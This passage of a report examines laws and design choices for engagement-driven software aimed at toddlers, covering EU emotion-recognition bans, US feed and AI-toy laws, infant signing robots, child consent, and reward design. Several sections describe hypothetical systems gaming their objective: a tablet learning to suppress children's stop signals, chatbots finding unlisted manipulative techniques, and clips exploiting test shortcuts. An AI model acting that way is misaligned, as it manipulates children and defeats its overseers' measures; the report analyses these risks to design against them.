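The AI Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, as Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains. The ban applies to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the Act defines more broadly than the GDPR does. The data doesn't have to be capable of identifying anyone, so measurements of a child's facial movements can count.

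Gordon and colleagues' robot estimated preschoolers' feelings from their faces. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, but a company that sold such a robot to European preschools would very probably break the ban.

Under the Commission's guidelines, some eye tracking is lawful. For example, a school may track where students look during an online exam to detect cheating, because the software does not infer emotions. This would become unlawful if the software also used the eye movements to detect anxiety. The guidelines also treat the use of emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited.

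If a nursery used the tablet, the ban could have the perverse result of restricting software that responds to a child's distress more clearly than it restricts software that uses the child's gaze as a reward. Software rewarded for each second a child faced the screen might escape the ban, because it need not infer any emotion. Software that stopped the clip when it recognised distress would be inferring an emotion, so it would need the safety exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly. Detecting tiredness would be allowed, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

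The ban does not apply at home, where the Act instead classes emotion recognition as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the maker of a home tablet that inferred emotions would have to manage the tablet's risks and consider whether it was likely to affect children badly. A tablet that only counted seconds of looking could again fall outside this category.

International guidance goes further on children. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It mainly concerns devices that record or alter brain activity, but it also addresses other bodily data, such as eye movements, used to infer mental states. It advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology on children and young people, whose brains are still developing. A toy that used a headband to learn which stories produced the strongest brain response would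 conflict with that advice even if the child's parents had agreed. The recommendation does not bind companies unless governments turn it into law.

### Feed laws in New York and California

American states have mostly regulated social media. New York and California have three laws between them that restrict feeds for minors.

| Law | Age covered | Main restriction | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
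| California's SB 976 (2024) | Under 18 | A personalised feed requires a parent's consent, and parents get a default limit of one hour a day that they can change | Feed rules already apply to users known to be minors; rules on checking age apply from 1 January 2027 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Under 18 | An "addictive feed" or night-time notifications require a parent's consent | 25 January 2027 |
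| California's AB 1709 (2026) | Under 16 | Platforms may not provide personalised feeds or autoplay | January 2027, unless a court blocks it |

New York published its final rules on 28 July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). The law lets parents allow their child a personalised feed. The industry group NetChoice still objects, in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, that the state is replacing parents.

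These laws cover much less than their language about addiction suggests. SB 976's definition of an addictive feed covers feeds that select or rank user-shared media based on information about the user or the user's device, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The tablet's own clips would not count, because users did not supply them. New York's law also concerns user-generated content, and applies where personalised feeds account for at least 20% of user traffic interactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026).

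SB 976 defines an addictive feed by the data it uses, regardless of what the feed is trained to achieve. A feed tuned to help teenagers get to sleep would count as addictive if it learned from their behaviour. The law exempts media that a user "expressly and unambiguously" requested, and requests to block something or show it less. It therefore treats explicit feedback more leniently than implicit feedback, much as the EU guidelines do.

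The April 2026 bill version of the California Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026) came closer to regulating the goal itself. It defined an addictive feature as a psychologically exploitative one "intended to maximize engagement" that foreseeably leads to compulsive use. Under this kind of definition, the reward a company used in training would be strong evidence of its intention. Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, says the law signed on 10 September lets platforms offer accounts to under-16s only if the accounts have no personalised feeds, autoplay or other addictive features.

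Arkansas instead tried to regulate the effect on children, by making platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behaviour in minors. In April 2026 a federal judge blocked enforcement against NetChoice's members, finding those provisions likely too vague, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026). Checking which data a feed uses is easier than proving what caused a child's compulsive viewing, which may help explain why SB 976 has so far done better in court.

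None of these laws deals well with a toddler using a parent's phone, because an age check that confirms the account holder is an adult would leave the personalised feed running.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

The companies argue that restrictions on personalised feeds violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused NetChoice's request to block SB 976's feed rules. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed briefs supporting the law, describes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). After the ruling, Google, Meta and TikTok brought separate cases with evidence about their own feeds.

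In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila rejected their requests too. Each company had argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find the content interesting. The judge held that the companies do not make that judgement, because their algorithms predict what will keep each user engaged without regard to what the content means. He called the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies also pointed out that their employees had chosen to maximise engagement, but the judge replied that choosing this goal does not express a message either.

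The judge distinguished personalisation from content moderation, in which a company applies its own standards about what is acceptable. By the same reasoning, a service whose staff picked each story for toddlers would have a stronger claim to free-speech protection than one that chose them by viewing time. If higher courts agree with the judge, states will have more freedom to regulate what a feed maximises.

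The Ninth Circuit described a range from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that show users their "revealed preferences". That distinction may help a court decide whether the platform is speaking, but it does not establish that users want what they see. Nor does a feed simply mirror a toddler's preferences, since a toddler's eyes may follow movement alone and the feed can change the child's habits of attention.

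The dispute continues. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the rules while the companies appealed (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). California filed its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). In November, the three companies also sued to block California's new restrictions (Lecher, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, 2026).

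### AI toys and companions

California's SB 867, signed on 10 September 2026, bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* (2026), and ends on 1 January 2031. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, says the pause is meant to give lawmakers time to update the rules before such toys become available to children.

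The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. This definition excludes some voice-controlled speakers and chatbots that talk only about a video game.

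The ban does not depend on how the toy was trained. It would cover a talking bear that ended every conversation after five minutes and had never learned from a child's attention. It might not cover the gaze-trained tablet, whose voices select and play clips but do not necessarily answer the child. A blanket ban is easier to enforce than a rule about training, because an inspector can check whether a bear holds a conversation without seeing the company's code. But a maker could remove the chatbot and keep rewarding the software for each second a child looks.

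California also tightened its rules for chatbots outside toys. TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026) reports that the governor's office said the package included the country's first requirements for independent child safety audits. Such an audit could assess the reward used in training if auditors could see what the company had trained its chatbot to maximise.

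Washington State's 2026 law on companion chatbots comes closer to restricting engagement as a goal. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques with minors, such as discouraging a child from ending a conversation. Because the rule covers what the chatbot does, a regulator can look for breaches in transcripts. But a chatbot rewarded for longer conversations could learn a technique that nobody had listed, such as starting a new story whenever a child's answers became short.

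## Using attention signals without maximising them

A law can forbid a technique, but the developer still has to choose what to train the software for. A tablet could use a toddler's gaze to time the start of a story or to detect when to stop, and neither use requires rewarding the software when the child looks. Most of the evidence on such designs comes from very small studies or from related fields, such as research ethics.

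### Choosing the moment

More than 90% of deaf babies have hearing parents, few of whom know much sign language, so many of these babies get little language they can perceive in their first year. *Teaching language to deaf infants with a robot and a virtual human* (Scassellati, Brawer and colleagues, 2018) describes a system meant to help babies aged 6 to 12 months. A small robot draws the baby's gaze and directs it to a screen, where an animated figure signs short nursery rhymes in American Sign Language. The team reports that the system engaged both deaf and hearing babies in case studies.

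A companion paper, *Multimodal Dialogue Management for Multiparty Interaction with Infants* (Nasihati Gilani, Hee and colleagues, 2018), describes how the system timed its responses. Every half second, an eye tracker classified the baby's gaze as on the robot, on the figure, between them or elsewhere. A thermal camera measured the temperature of the tip of the baby's nose. Based on earlier research, the software treated a rise as a sign of interest and a fall as a sign of distress or disengagement. A human observer pressed buttons to report behaviour such as pointing or clapping. The software followed fixed rules, starting a rhyme when the baby was looking at the figure and the thermal signal was positive. The signals determined when the baby saw a rhyme, but people had chosen the rhymes in advance and the software did not learn to make the baby look for longer.

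*Can a Signing Virtual Human Engage a Baby's Attention?* (Nasihati Gilani, Traum and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight babies aged 7 to 13 months, one of them deaf, stayed engaged with a signing virtual human for an average of 3 minutes 40 seconds. The four babies analysed more closely responded to 85% of the rhymes and 37% of the periods when the figure stood idle. They babbled with their hands or copied signs in response to 31% of the rhymes and 10% of the idle periods.

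Neither paper tested whether the babies learned any signs or compared the system with one that signed at random moments, so the timing may have made no difference. The link between nose temperature and readiness to learn is also uncertain. *New Frontiers for Applications of Thermal Infrared Imaging Devices* describes an experiment in which the nose temperature of 3- to 4-month-olds differed between a period when their mothers stopped responding and a later period of toy play. That suggests the signal changes with social contact, but readiness for language is a much more specific state.

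One result counts against rewarding attention. The parents stayed out of the interaction for about two and a half minutes and could then join in. After that, the babies responded to 60% of what the figure did, down from 80%, mainly because they spent less time gazing at it. But the share of responses that included hand babbling or copied signs rose. The phase with parents always came second, so practice may explain some of the rise. Even so, a system rewarded for how long babies looked at it would have received less reward once the parents could join in.

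The fixed rules also sometimes made the figure compete with parents for a baby's attention. When a 12-month-old turned to look at his mother, as babies do to check how a parent is reacting, the figure signed to him to get his attention back. A system that used gaze only for timing could have waited for him to turn back.

### Treating turning away as refusal

Researchers who study people unable to consent have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Child's objection to non-beneficial research* (Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki, 2015) compares two standards. Under the capacity-based standard, a child's objection counts only if the child understands enough to be able to agree. Under the distress-based standard, an objection counts if the child finds the procedure unpleasant and shows it.

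Waligora and colleagues argue that when a study offers a child no direct benefit, researchers should also respect objections based on distress. Taking part is good but not a duty, and an adult can refuse without reading the information sheet. They see no reason to require better grounds from a child. The argument also applies to the tablet, because a toddler has no duty to watch a clip.

It is weaker when the person could gain something important that they can't get elsewhere. *Children and bioethics* describes this as one of the few reasons for overriding a young child's dissent. A deaf baby who sees no sign language at home might be such a case, but the researchers in the signing study still ended each session as soon as the baby became distracted or fussy.

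Dementia research has similar rules, including the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*'s protection for signs of resistance. The American guide *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* says sustained dissent should usually prevail even if a surrogate has consented. Researchers may first try to deal with whatever is upsetting the person, but may not cajole them. If the person's response remains ambiguous, researchers should usually leave them out of the study.

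Signs of refusal are easy to misread. According to international guidelines quoted by Waligora and colleagues, an infant may cry or withdraw at almost any stimulus, and the guidelines rely on parents to interpret the behaviour. A person with dementia who walks out of an examination room may be refusing, or may be agitated for another reason. A lack of protest is not agreement either. *Helping Them Decide* suggests that young children may not know they are allowed to object.

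Software would also raise many false alarms, because distress is rare. Suppose a child is distressed in 1% of ten-second stretches, and the software detects 80% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 stretches it would raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, or about one alarm every minute and a half. Many false alarms are acceptable, because each one only pauses the clip briefly, while missing real distress leaves the clip playing to a distressed child. But parents would probably switch off a tablet that kept shutting down. A better first response is to fade the sound and freeze the picture, and to call an adult if the signs continue.

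### The incentive to suppress the stop signal

Even careful researchers have reasons to keep a session going. *Early differences in auditory processing relate to Autism Spectrum Disorder traits* set out an order of responses for babies who grimaced or turned away. Experimenters first offered silent toys or blew bubbles, and the parent then tried cuddles, a teething ring, and a dummy or snack. They took a break only if all this failed. The researchers wanted the babies to be comfortable, but also to collect as much data as possible. In *Overcoming hurdles to intervention studies with autistic children with profound communication difficulties*, researchers say that all behaviour communicates something, yet they often responded to crying or shouting with a toy, a treat or a YouTube video so that testing could continue.

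Those sessions were short, and adults were there to notice if a child had had enough. A tablet rewarded whenever a child looks at it would have the same incentive to hold the child's attention, but all day. Adding a pause would not remove that incentive, because the tablet loses reward as soon as the child turns away, before any pause begins.

The developer could credit the tablet with the points it would probably have earned during the pause. The tablet would then no longer lose points by pausing, but it would still lose them when the child turns away. If the credit is too large, the tablet can earn more by provoking a pause than by playing a dull clip.

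It is safer to exclude looking from the reward and have a separate program control the pause, with settings that training cannot change. Even then, if the reward is based on a vocabulary test, training may favour clips that discourage stopping, because children who stop early will probably learn fewer words. The maker could check for this by having people watch a sample of recordings, with the parents' permission, and count the times children seemed to want to stop. If the software paused less often but the human counts did not fall, the software would be missing signals it used to detect. If both fell, the clips might have improved, or the children might have found it harder to turn away.

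### Asking young children

A developer could reward the tablet for what children say about the clips, but the usual questions do not work at 18 months. In four experiments, *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003) found that 2-year-olds were consistently biased towards "yes". Results at age 3 were mixed. Children of 4 and 5 showed no bias on questions they could understand, but tended to say "no" to questions they could not. Mehrani and Peterson (2017), in *Interviewing preschoolers*, also found that 177 Persian-speaking children aged 2 to 6 tended to answer questions about household objects in the direction the wording suggested. If a tablet asked "Shall we watch it again?", many 2-year-olds would probably say "yes" whatever they thought of the clip.

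Asking a young child to choose between two options causes a different problem, because the child can be biased towards the one named last. Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019), in *Cake or broccoli?*, asked 24 children aged about 21 to 27 months questions such as whether a toy bear should take a lunchbox or a backpack to school. Later they asked again with the options reversed. Children who answered aloud named the second option 85.2% of the time. When they pointed at pictures instead, they chose it 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. Only about a fifth of the answers were given by pointing, mostly by children who had not answered the spoken question, so the difference may not be due only to how they answered. The result still suggests that a tablet should show two pictures, let the child touch one, and swap their positions on different days.

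Rating scales suit older children. The Smileyometer is a row of five faces, ranging up to "Brilliant", that researchers use to ask how much fun something was. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews two decades of its use. In one study, more than 40% of children aged 7 to 9 gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of those aged 12 and 13. Researchers often use the Smileyometer alongside the Again Again table, where children answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether they would like to do an activity again.

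Pain research gives clearer age limits. According to IASP's *Can preschool-age children reliably report the intensity of their pain?*, few 3-year-olds can use a standard pain scale. Asking first whether anything hurts, and then whether the hurt is small, medium or large, seemed to help 4-year-olds but not 3-year-olds. However, after a day or two of practice, preschoolers recovering from surgery learned to use a scale well.

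| Method | Ages at which it works | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes-or-no question | From about 4 | Younger children tend to say "yes" |
| Spoken choice of two | From about 3 | Younger children tend to repeat the last option |
| Pointing at one of two pictures | Tested from about 21 months | Ranks only the two options shown |
| Standard pain scale | Most children from 5, many at 4 | Few 3-year-olds can grade their pain |
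| Smileyometer | Used mostly at 6 to 11 | Younger children favour the top scores |

Repeating a question can also change the answer. In an experiment from *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, 14 of 22 children switched their guess when an adult who knew the right answer asked a neutral follow-up question, compared with 7 of 22 when the adult did not know it. If a tablet asked "Are you sure?" each time a child chose to stop, some children could change their minds even though the wording put no pressure on them.

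Even an unbiased answer shows only what the child likes or wants next. If each request for another clip counted as a reward, training could favour clips that stop just before the story ends.

### Caregivers' ratings and later outcomes

Adults can report things that a toddler can't. The pain researchers recommend adding an adult's observations to a 4-year-old's own rating, at least at first. But adults make errors of judgement too. According to the guide to research with older adults, surrogates' beliefs about what people would want often differ from what those people say.

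If the maker asks parents how satisfied they are with the tablet, their answers may reward long, quiet sessions much as a camera would. The maker would do better to ask at bedtime about things the parent has seen, such as whether the child complained when the screen went off, played afterwards or fell asleep easily. The tablet could choose clips in different ways on different days without telling the parent which method it was using, so that the parent's opinion of the method could not affect the answers.

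A reward based on learning or sleep comes closer to what matters than one based on attention. Park and colleagues' storytelling robot already used a reward based partly on learning. Sleep is harder to use because dozens of clips, a nap, a cold or a noisy street may all affect a single night, so the software could not tell which clip had helped. It could still learn from many evenings whether slow programmes before bed led to better sleep than fast ones. Sleep measures need careful interpretation, since a child may also fall asleep quickly from exhaustion.

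### A noisy test of welfare

These measures are all much less precise than a count of seconds, but choosing clips with an imprecise measure can still work better. In the earlier example, a clip's welfare was B − 0.3S, where B is its benefit (variance 1) and S its salience (variance 4). Picking the most-watched of 100 clips gave an expected welfare of −0.22, slightly worse than picking at random.

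Suppose the maker instead has a test whose score is the clip's true welfare plus random noise with a variance of 4. The calculation has three steps:

1. The variance of welfare is 1 + 0.09 × 4 = 1.36. Adding the noise gives test scores a variance of 5.36 and a standard deviation of about 2.32.
2. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.81.
3. Welfare accounts for 1.36/5.36, or about a quarter, of the variance in scores. The chosen clip's expected welfare is therefore about a quarter of 5.81, or +1.47.

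The test's scores are mostly noise, yet the test achieves half of the +2.9 that a perfect measure would give. Attention does worse, even though the example assumes the camera measures it without error. The noise is as likely to favour a good clip as a bad one, whereas attention consistently favours salient clips, which do harm.

More data widens the gap between choosing clips by test and choosing them by attention. If the maker averages four independent tests of each clip, expected welfare rises to about +2.2, but measuring attention four times doesn't change the result of choosing by attention. With 10,000 clips to choose from, choosing by a single test of each clip gives expected welfare of about +2.3, while choosing by attention gives −0.34.

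This advantage depends on the test remaining unbiased. Suppose children take the test straight after the clip and answer more readily when excited, so that each point of salience adds g points to the score. The chosen clip's expected welfare is then proportional to 1.36 − 1.2g. It falls to about +0.84 when g is 0.5, and it is negative when g is above about 1.13, because the test has then become another measure of what excites children.

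Clips can also raise test scores without exciting children. If a vocabulary test always uses the same picture of a duck, a clip can show that picture repeatedly, and a child may then point to it correctly without recognising a duck in the park. Software that generates its own clips would have far more scope to find such shortcuts than software that chooses from a fixed library. Changing the pictures and testing children some days later would make it harder to raise scores this way.

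### Capping attention

Even a good test leaves room for error, so a developer can also limit how much attention the tablet takes. With a limit of 20 minutes a day, the objective becomes:

Maximise expected benefit, subject to minutes of use ≤ 20 for each child each day

The developer could instead subtract a penalty for every minute:

Maximise expected benefit − λ × expected minutes of use

Here λ is the number of points subtracted for each minute. The two can lead to the same session. Suppose the estimated benefit of minute t is 1.5 − 0.05t points, so each minute adds slightly less than the one before. If λ is 0.5, the tablet stops after 20 minutes, because the estimated benefit of the next minute is less than λ.

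Now suppose the software finds a way to raise the estimate by one point per minute without helping the child. With the penalty, it continues for 40 minutes, because a high enough score can outweigh the penalty whether or not the score is accurate. With the cap, it still stops at 20 minutes, however high the score is.

The cap should count minutes of play, not minutes of detected looking, because otherwise a camera that missed half the child's looking would double the length of the session. It should also apply to each child separately, because an average of 20 minutes would allow one child to watch for two hours if five others watched nothing.

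A cap limits harm but does not improve the clips. Software rewarded when a child looks at the screen could still fill the 20 minutes with its most gripping clips. Setting the limit also takes judgement, and some children would lose viewing time that was doing them good.

Ending the session when the story ends can help keep the tablet within its limit. The screen goes dark, and nothing more plays until an adult starts it. Unlike autoplay, this lets the parent decide after each story whether to play another. A tired parent may start another every time, so the limit is still necessary.

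### Audits against an unseen outcome

An outside auditor can check the whole system against an outcome that the maker has never used to train or adjust it. If the tablet is trained on vocabulary test scores, for example, the auditor could measure how much parents and children talk at home. Because the software has not been trained to improve that measure, a good result is more likely to reflect a real benefit.

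Such an audit would need roughly 390 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect that Essex and colleagues estimated for fantastical cartoons. A smaller audit could easily find nothing even if the tablet did some harm.

The outcome also loses its value if the maker keeps trying until it passes. If a useless version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the maker submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Auditors therefore need to count every attempt and sometimes change the measure.

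Processing the video on the tablet protects the family's recordings, but it can make an audit harder because nobody outside the home can see what the software did. The tablet could log the clips it played, why it chose them and each pause, without keeping any video. Auditors should also test tablets that families have used for months, because a new one has not yet learned anything about a particular child.
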